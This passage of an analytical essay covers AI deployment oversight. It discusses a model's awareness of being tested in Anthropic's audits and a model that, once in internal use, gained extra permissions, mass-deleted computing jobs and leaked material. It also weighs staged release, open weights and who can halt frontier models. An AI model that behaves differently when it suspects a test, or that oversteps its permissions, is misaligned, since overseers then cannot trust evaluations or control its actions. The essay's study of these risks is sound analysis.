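Some models write that they suspect a test, but the suspicion can also appear only in a model's internal activity. To look for this, Anthropic's researchers used a tool that turns that activity into a short description in words. They applied it just before the model replied and had an AI model check whether the description mentioned a test. They excluded scenarios in which the model was openly told about a test.

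In about 29% of transcripts from its main audit, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test. That figure appears to count separate conversations. Of the individual replies, 7.6% showed awareness of a test, spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 sampled replies from real internal use showed such awareness, or roughly 0.3%. The rate was nearly 30 times as high in the audit, though the real work rarely involved such high stakes.

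The model was especially likely to suspect a test in scenarios about its own shutdown, about agents with a lot of freedom in high-stakes situations, and about agents that stumble on evidence of wrongdoing. These are some of the cases safety reviewers most want to know about. If the model suspected a test in 90% of such conversations, only one in ten would show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the testers would need ten times as many conversations to get the same evidence. The damage would be limited if suspicion were spread evenly across scenarios. Even if the model never misbehaved when it suspected a test, an audit with 29% of conversations affected would still detect 71% of the misbehaviour, and the testers could correct for the rest.

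Some evidence suggests that the model's awareness of being tested was not hiding severe misbehavior. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in an early version, the model became moderately more willing to help with harmful requests. Deception and attempts to gain power hardly changed, and overall it still misbehaved less than Anthropic's two previous models did without suppression. However, Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that this method would reliably expose a model that behaves well only in tests. The researchers also did not use the method in the most realistic sessions, in which the model worked on real, isolated computers.

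The reasons the company gave are enough to explain what the 24-hour review missed, and there is no sign that the model's awareness of being tested was the cause. But that awareness does limit how much a longer review of the same kind could achieve. More sessions make rare behaviour easier to catch, but if the model recognizes the scenario as a test, repeating it a thousand times will mostly measure how the model behaves in tests.

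Anthropic therefore treats monitored internal use as its main safeguard against the problem. A model that concluded it was being tested while doing real work would be wrong. But everyday work is less varied and less hostile than an audit, so it won't reveal how the model behaves in strange or extreme situations. A board would want evidence from both audits and internal use, and the evidence from internal use exists only after somebody has approved that use.

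### Two readings of the case

The case can be seen as a success for staged review. The model did real work inside Anthropic, where staff could monitor it, before any wide release. Monitoring exposed the problem within six weeks, and the company changed the training. Anthropic says it added exercises that penalized the model for gaining extra permissions, destroying things or doing much more than the user had asked. The exercises did not copy the situations in which the incidents had occurred, so any improvement in those situations suggests that the model learned something general. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake, but the company saw no more misbehaviour as severe as before. It also warned its outside partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

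The episode can also be seen as a failure of the review, which Anthropic set up to protect its internal systems. The reviewers approved the model for internal use, and it then broke rules on those systems. The company admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them. It thinks the risk turned out to be manageable, but says that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent".

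The claim that monitoring caught the problems before release also needs qualifying. Some outside pilot users had also received early versions, although they reported no serious incidents. The main monitoring system examines what a model has already done. That is good enough when someone can rerun a cancelled test, but it can't make leaked material secret again. In two cases, the system flagged the mass deletion of computing jobs but did not alert the staff who review such reports.

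The review therefore failed at its immediate purpose, but the monitoring after it worked fairly well. The reviewers might have limited the damage by widening access more gradually, but a small group takes much longer to find a rare problem. If 20 people each generate 500 completions a day, then by the 3/r rule they need three days for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour, and 150 days for a 1-in-500,000 behaviour. A thousand people working at the same rate would have the same chance of seeing the rarer behaviour in three days, but on systems where it could do more harm.

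No review of a practical length can find the rarest behaviours. Whoever approves wider use has to assume that some will occur, and ask what the model could damage and whether anyone could repair the damage. In this case, that might have meant denying the model access to shared computing jobs and confidential material for the first few weeks, even though the test results were good.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili, who work on security policy, draw a similar lesson. They accept that testing before deployment is necessary but think it can't be the main form of control. They would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident-handling procedures, and repeated authorization. The incidents support their case for monitoring. Of these measures, Anthropic's account describes repeated authorization least. The research leaders decided once to lift the block, and the account mentions no fixed date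 on which they had to decide again.

### Whether Anthropic repeated the review

Anthropic said in April that the review had been worthwhile and that it would run similar reviews for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on an earlier version, so that technical faults would not use up the 24 hours, and to run more of the tests inside the tools that staff use.

The section headings in later system cards don't show whether Anthropic repeated the review, whether any later review lasted longer than a day, or whether one has ever stopped a model. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has no section on a review before internal use, although Anthropic writes that staff made substantial use of early versions before the release. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 has no such section either. Anthropic may have left the section out because the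 review had become routine.

The problems the review was meant to catch still occur. In both June and September, monitoring of internal use again found models getting round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions. Each figure is only an upper limit, so they don't show whether the behaviour has become rarer. Anthropic also found Mythos 5 somewhat more likely than many of its recent models to consider that it might be in a test, although different ways of measuring this gave inconsistent results. Suppressing this evaluation awareness again made no dramatic difference to the model's behaviour.

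Anthropic has become less confident overall. In June it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "very low", after correcting a summary that had said "low" (Anthropic, 2026). In September it raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during hacking tests. It has since said it has introduced more thorough monitoring, made its training and test environments more secure, and begun setting up a regular process, separate from the system cards, for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour. That process would be a natural way to publish the results of reviews before internal use.

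Better monitoring is important if reviews like this one miss rare problems, because monitoring then has to catch most of them. It can do so only where it is switched on. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz lists among the report's disclosures an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

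## Learning from release: consent, irreversible steps and the power to stop

Monitoring detects a problem only after it has begun, and staged review exposes a few people to a danger before many. With both methods, reviewers therefore learn about harm partly by letting some of it happen. Volunteers in a drug trial sign consent forms, but hardly any of the employees, customers and strangers put at risk by an AI model have agreed to take part in a test.

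### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that introducing a new technology into society is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. He counts a technology as experimental if people have too little experience with it to judge its social benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental in just one respect. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years but have very little experience of storing the waste, which must be stored safely for up to 10,000 years.

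Regulators usually judge new technologies either by effects that scientists can prove or by scenarios whose probability nobody knows. Van de Poel thinks both methods can miss what later happens, and he would instead ask whether introducing the technology is a responsible experiment. To work out what that requires, he examined the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration on medical research and the approval criteria in section 46.111 of the US rules on human research. He matched their articles to four principles of medical ethics, then adapted the results to new technologies, which can endanger whole communities at once and in unforeseen ways.

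| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | (1) No other reasonable way of learning about the risks and benefits remains. (2) Someone monitors the data and the risks, with care for privacy. (3) The people in charge can change or stop the experiment, and are willing to. (4) They contain risks as far as is reasonable. (5) They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more. (6) They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in. (7) The experiment does not undermine resilience, the ability to cope with surprises. |
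| Doing good | (8) It is reasonable to expect social benefits. (9) It is clear who is responsible for each task, from setting up the experiment to stopping it. |
| Respect for persons | (10) The subjects know about the experiment. (11) Democratically legitimate bodies approve it. (12) The subjects can influence how it runs. (13) They can withdraw. |
| Justice | (14) Vulnerable people stay out, receive extra protection or benefit particularly. (15) Hazards and benefits fall fairly. (16) Any harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims receive compensation. |

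Van de Poel drops the US requirement to weigh risks against expected benefits, because nobody can do so without fairly accurate knowledge of both. He asks only whether it is reasonable to expect some benefit to society.

He also says that strong enough moral reasons can override any of the conditions, and that nobody should use them as a checklist. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a broadly sympathetic blog post, raises the question of how this would work in practice. If no condition is essential, a developer and its critics can disagree about whether meeting twelve of the sixteen is enough.

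### Containment, small steps and monitoring

Under the first condition, a company must learn what it reasonably can from tests before releasing a chatbot to the public. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery before the April 2025 update, so it should not have left users to discover the problem.

The company can limit what the chatbot does by denying it access to email, payments or other people's files. It has much less control over the effects of what the chatbot tells people. Once a user has read bad advice about a medicine, the company can't stop them from following it.

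Releasing the chatbot in small steps limits the number of people at risk, if the steps are long enough. Suppose it makes one user in 10,000 seriously ill, and the illness takes three months to show. If the company admits 100 million people on the first day, about 10,000 will fall ill, compared with about ten if it admits 100,000 and waits three months. But if it starts with 100,000 and multiplies the number of users by ten every month, it will have 10 million after two months. About 1,000 of them will fall ill, but no cases will have appeared yet. Each step has to last longer than the harm takes to show, which is hard for a company that wants to grow quickly.

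Monitoring conflicts with privacy, so van de Poel put the two in the same condition. The conversations most worth checking are often those of people in distress, and much of the harm happens offline. A company could recruit volunteers who agree to let researchers read their conversations and ask about their health for several months. By the 3/r rule, it would need 30,000 volunteers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of an illness that affects one user in 10,000. A large company could afford a panel that size, but a single case would probably look like a coincidence. Researchers would need many more volunteers and a comparison group to show that the chatbot caused the illness.

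### What only real use can teach

Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, looks at research that deliberately tests language models in the places where people live and work, which is a narrower subject than van de Poel's. He argues that laboratory benchmarks may cover only the abilities that testers already know about, that their results may not hold outside the laboratory, and that a test of "fairness" may not measure fairness. He also argues that no test of the model can measure some effects, such as lost jobs, because they are not properties of the model.

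Real use can show how well a model does a particular job, which model does it best, and what rules an institution needs in order to use one responsibly. Mollen mentions New York City's public schools, which tried models for lesson planning, and the US Defense Department, which tested five models partly to see whether they could speed up access to internal information. Real use can also reveal effects on people's rights that nobody had considered.

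These lessons can go out of date quickly. In a 2023 study that Mollen cites, researchers tested fraudulent emails on 112 Harvard students, and the emails written by people worked far better than those written by AI. That result is a poor guide to models released since. Most of the examples also involved a limited group in one institution, so they are much better evidence for small trials in real settings than for giving a model to everyone to see what happens.

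Van de Poel expects small, closely monitored introductions to reveal harm early, while it is still easy to correct. Mollen doubts that the correction will follow. A manufacturer can redesign the part of a toaster that overheats, but a developer can't stop a language model from giving harmful advice by replacing a single part. A school or ministry that runs a trial often only rents access to the model, so it can change how it uses the model or stop the trial, but it can't repair the model.

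Events since then partly support him. After retraining Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw no more of its worst misbehaviour, but in some models the repairs that Dubiński and colleagues tried only hid the problem. Developers can often make a fault rarer but struggle to prove that it has gone, so withdrawing a model is more dependable than repairing it.

### Consent and fairness

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who described engineering as social experimentation in a 1983 textbook, wanted to judge such experiments by informed consent. Van de Poel gives three reasons why this fails for new technologies. Nobody can identify everyone a technology might affect. Requiring each person's consent would give every individual a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. And the information a rational person would want may not exist yet. He therefore requires instead that the public be informed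 and that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment. His other conditions are meant partly to prevent the majority from sacrificing a few people for its own benefit.

Chatbot users accept terms of service. After Facebook ran an experiment on its users, critics asked whether accepting the terms amounted to informed consent, according to *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*. A chatbot company can't warn people of a harm it doesn't know about. It could still tell them that the model is new and that nobody has studied its effects over months of use, and explain how to go back to the old version. Terms of service don't cover people who never use the chatbot, such as someone who loses her savings to a fraudster who uses it.

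Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, argues that tests in real settings involve what he calls coupling. If researchers set up an experiment in a street, people can no longer walk down the street without becoming subjects. How much this matters depends on what people would have to give up to avoid the experiment, and on how risky it is. An adult who tries a chatbot out of curiosity can stop using it and lose nothing. A pupil whose school marks homework with it, or a claimant whose benefits office uses it, can't easily refuse, so the company owes them more protection.

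Researchers who test AI in real settings often don't know who their subjects are, so they can't ask for consent, give extra protection to vulnerable people or compensate the injured. Mollen concludes that ethicists can't simply apply the existing rules of research ethics to these tests and will have to develop new ones.

The risks may also fall on the wrong people. Mollen warns that companies may run tests where regulation is weakest and keep what they learn to themselves. If a company tried each new version on its free users and sold only the proven version to businesses, the free users would bear most of the risk.

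Many companies can run such tests without any ethics review. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, argues that no meaningful difference justifies strict rules for university researchers and none for companies that do the same thing. The gap also lets a university leave the sensitive part of a joint project to its commercial partner. He points to the EU AI Act's conditions for testing high-risk systems in real settings as one model for mandatory rules. They include informed consent, protection for vulnerable groups and a registered plan submitted to the authorities. He acknowledges that a company will struggle to meet these conditions if it can't identify its subjects.

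### Whether the word "experiment" adds anything

In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), the philosopher Martin Peterson criticizes three possible motives for doing so. He and van de Poel had been arguing about the approach since 2013, when van de Poel published a reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments*. Peterson objected that the approach replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with a different one. According to *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press's summary of a textbook chapter, the new question is whether the technology is "an ethically acceptable social experiment", which might be easier to answer.

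Treating release as an experiment on the public doesn't obviously make ethics review easier. Somebody still has to consider harm, benefit, consent and fairness to decide whether the experiment is acceptable.

Van de Poel's conditions are largely about how people introduce a technology, whereas people usually ask whether the technology itself is acceptable, before anyone has used it. The same chatbot might be acceptable if the company releases it gradually and can switch it off, and unacceptable otherwise. But an ordinary ethical assessment can also take account of the manner of release, and a regulator can demand an off switch without calling the chatbot an experiment. Peterson is therefore probably right that the word "experiment" adds little. The conditions have to be justified on their own merits, and most of them can be. The word is useful mainly as a reminder to continue the assessment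 after the launch.

Mollen lists other critics who think the word "experiment" has lost its meaning through overuse, or that these "experiments" differ too much from scientific ones. A scientist usually controls an experiment from outside, whereas a company that releases a chatbot is only one of many parties whose actions affect the result, along with customers, rivals and governments. Mollen avoids the dispute by studying only cases where someone sets out to learn something. An A/B test like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-4o is an experiment in the ordinary sense, so Peterson's objection doesn't apply to it.

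From 1972 to 1995, the United States formally assessed technologies before their introduction, but Oxford University Press notes that no institution has formally tested the idea of treating them as continuing experiments.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge described a difficulty in controlling any new technology. At first the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows how it will affect society. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on it so much that it is hard to change.

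One response is to predict better at the beginning. Van de Poel thinks this is worthwhile but limited, partly because forecasters are drawn to thrilling scenarios. His example is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with the scenario, later admitted that it was unlikely and that other problems with nanotechnology deserved more attention. Mollen suggests that worries about superintelligent machines may be another example. This comparison looks less convincing now that Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risk that its own models will act against people's intentions.

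The other response is to keep the technology easy to change for longer, by introducing it gradually and correcting it along the way. Staged review is based on this idea, and it works only while people can still reverse the last step. Bergen, who studied plans to bury nuclear waste deep underground, argues that a technology is reversible only if people can stop developing and using it and can also undo its unwanted results. A chatbot company that switches off its model meets the first condition, but this does not undo anything for a user who gave up his medication.

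Bergen also describes how stopping becomes harder over time. A technology gets an early lead, sometimes by accident. Wider use makes it cheaper, its users become skilled with it, others adopt it because they expect it to win, and each new user makes it more useful to the rest. Each commitment takes some money or effort to reverse, and when commitments depend on one another, people can't reverse one without the others. A hospital that replaces its record system with one built on a particular model may have to retrain its staff and rewrite its contracts before it can leave. Bergen adds that rules, habits and institutional loyalty could in theory lock a technology in before it is widely used. A developer that has promised a model to its customers may therefore be less free to stop even before the release.

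Reviewers could slow this down by, for example, requiring customers to keep a working alternative during the first months, or forbidding the use of a new model in services that can't run without it. Such measures cost money, and the company has little reason to pay for them, since customers who can't leave are valuable to it.

### Open weights

Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. It published the model's weights on 4 November 2026, 12 days after releasing the model. Until then, it could have withdrawn the model and cut off every user. Now anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using it, whatever Moonshot or a government decides.

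| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The company decides which tools the model can use | Whoever runs a copy decides |
| Small steps | The company can admit users gradually | The first step can make the model available to everyone |
| Monitoring | The company can see how people use the model | The company sees only what users choose to report |
| Stopping | The company can withdraw the model within about a day | Nobody can recall the copies |
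| Undoing the harm | Only partly possible | Only partly possible, and copies can go on causing harm |

Twelve days of hosted use can reveal obvious faults, but not harm that takes months to appear. It is also weak evidence about the effects of releasing the weights, because people who download them can bypass the filters and remove the refusals that protected the hosted version.

Developers also cannot count on a limited release staying limited, so handing over the first copy of a model's weights may be the irreversible step. Meta released LLaMA's weights to researchers, and they became public within a week.

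Some remedies remain after release. *Experimenting with Nuclear Waste*, a set of slides that draws on Bergen's work, lists four ways to undo consequences: remediation, reconstruction, containment and compensation. If criminals use an open model to attack old software, the software's makers can repair the flaws and someone can compensate the victims. The developer can also withhold its next model. These measures limit the damage, but people remain exposed to the risks of the model already released.

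Open weights do better on some of van de Poel's other conditions. Researchers can examine the model without the company's permission, so the company doesn't keep all the knowledge to itself. Poorer institutions can share in the benefits, and no supplier can change or withdraw a model that a hospital depends on. These are good reasons to publish many models. But because nobody can correct a mistake after release, open weights need stronger evidence of safety beforehand than a hosted model does. Open release therefore raises the problem of advance review again, except that the reviewers have a finished model to test.

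Moonshot's comparison with closed models already on the market is a sensible way to estimate how much one release adds to the danger. If every developer uses it, however, the baseline rises with each new model, and nobody decides whether the total danger is acceptable.

### Who can stop a frontier model

Section 46.113 of the US rules lets an ethics board suspend or end its approval of a study if the researchers break the board's requirements or the study is associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. The board has to give its reasons and promptly inform the researchers, the institution and the head of the government agency concerned. Because the institution can't overrule the board, the researchers have to stop.

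No outside body has the power to stop work on a frontier model at every stage from training to release. A company's leaders can halt training or withdraw a hosted model, but they are also responsible for its sales. METR can examine some of Anthropic's evidence and publish its opinion, but it can't halt training or release. California's SB 53 provides for reports and fines, but not for a halt. The closest equivalent is Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and may fine it for not complying. This power covers models on the European market, so it is of little use for stopping a training run or internal deployment in California.

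In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Many prominent people signed it, but as Mollen notes, the pause never happened. The signatories could not force developers to stop, and any company that agreed would have risked falling behind the others.

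A body with real power to stop a model would need to see pre-release test results, incident totals and the developer's earlier forecasts. It would also need the right to order new tests, or it would see only what the company had thought to measure. Its members could not depend on the company for their pay or reappointment. They would have to act quickly, because an ethics board that meets once a month is too slow for a model with millions of users. One solution is to let one person on call order a halt of up to a week, which lapses unless the full body confirms it.

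Even people with this power may hesitate to use it, partly because money has already been spent. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and will bring in $700 million, and the company expects to pay $300 million for damage the model causes. Before training, the project would lose $100 million, so the company should cancel it. After training, the $500 million is gone either way, and releasing the model leaves the company $400 million better off than shelving it. Even without any error in reasoning, the company would cancel the plan if it expected to pay more than $200 million for damage, but would shelve the finished model only if it expected to pay more than $700 million. If it expects other people to bear most of the damage, the total damage would have to be even greater for the company to stop.

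Competition adds to the pressure not to halt, because the best models improve so quickly that a company that stops for three months returns to much stronger competitors. A regulator could remove most of that disadvantage by halting every developer's work on a dangerous kind of model, but only among companies in its jurisdiction.

Whoever decides to halt a model also risks blame for the lost sales, which everyone can see, but even if the model was dangerous, nobody can prove that halting it prevented a disaster. Approval that expires on a fixed date helps a little, because the people who want to continue then have to make their case again.

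### A late halt or a ban

Defenders of gradual release prefer it to forbidding every step whose harm nobody can predict, even if halts come late and the people in charge are reluctant to order them. They argue that a late halt does less damage than a ban, which gives up the benefits of every harmless model to avoid the harmful ones. Van de Poel cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that efforts to prevent every risk often leave people less able to cope with surprises.

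An invented example shows when the reply holds. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 100, with a 15% chance of also doing harm worth 1,000. Immediate full release has an expected value of 100 − 150 = −50, so a ban, worth 0, is better. Suppose instead that the developer first releases it to a few users, which would cause harm worth 50 if the model is dangerous. If the harm shows up in time and somebody stops the release, the loss is limited to 50.

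| Chance that a dangerous model is stopped after the first step | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 80% | +52 |
| 39% | About 0 |
| 24% | −19 |
| 0%, because the first step can't be undone | −50 |

Gradual release is much better than a ban when there is a good chance of stopping in time, even though it sometimes hurts the first users. The two are about equal when that chance is 39%. If monitoring would reveal the harm 80% of the time, the people in charge would have to act on about half of those warnings to reach 39%. The example ignores who bears the losses, and the first users might reasonably object to a plan that is better on average because they take the risk. It also depends on estimates of harm that nobody can make with confidence. The result for open weights depends less on those estimates. If full release is worse than a ban, publishing the weights as a first step is also worse than a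 ban, however closely the developer monitors their use afterwards.
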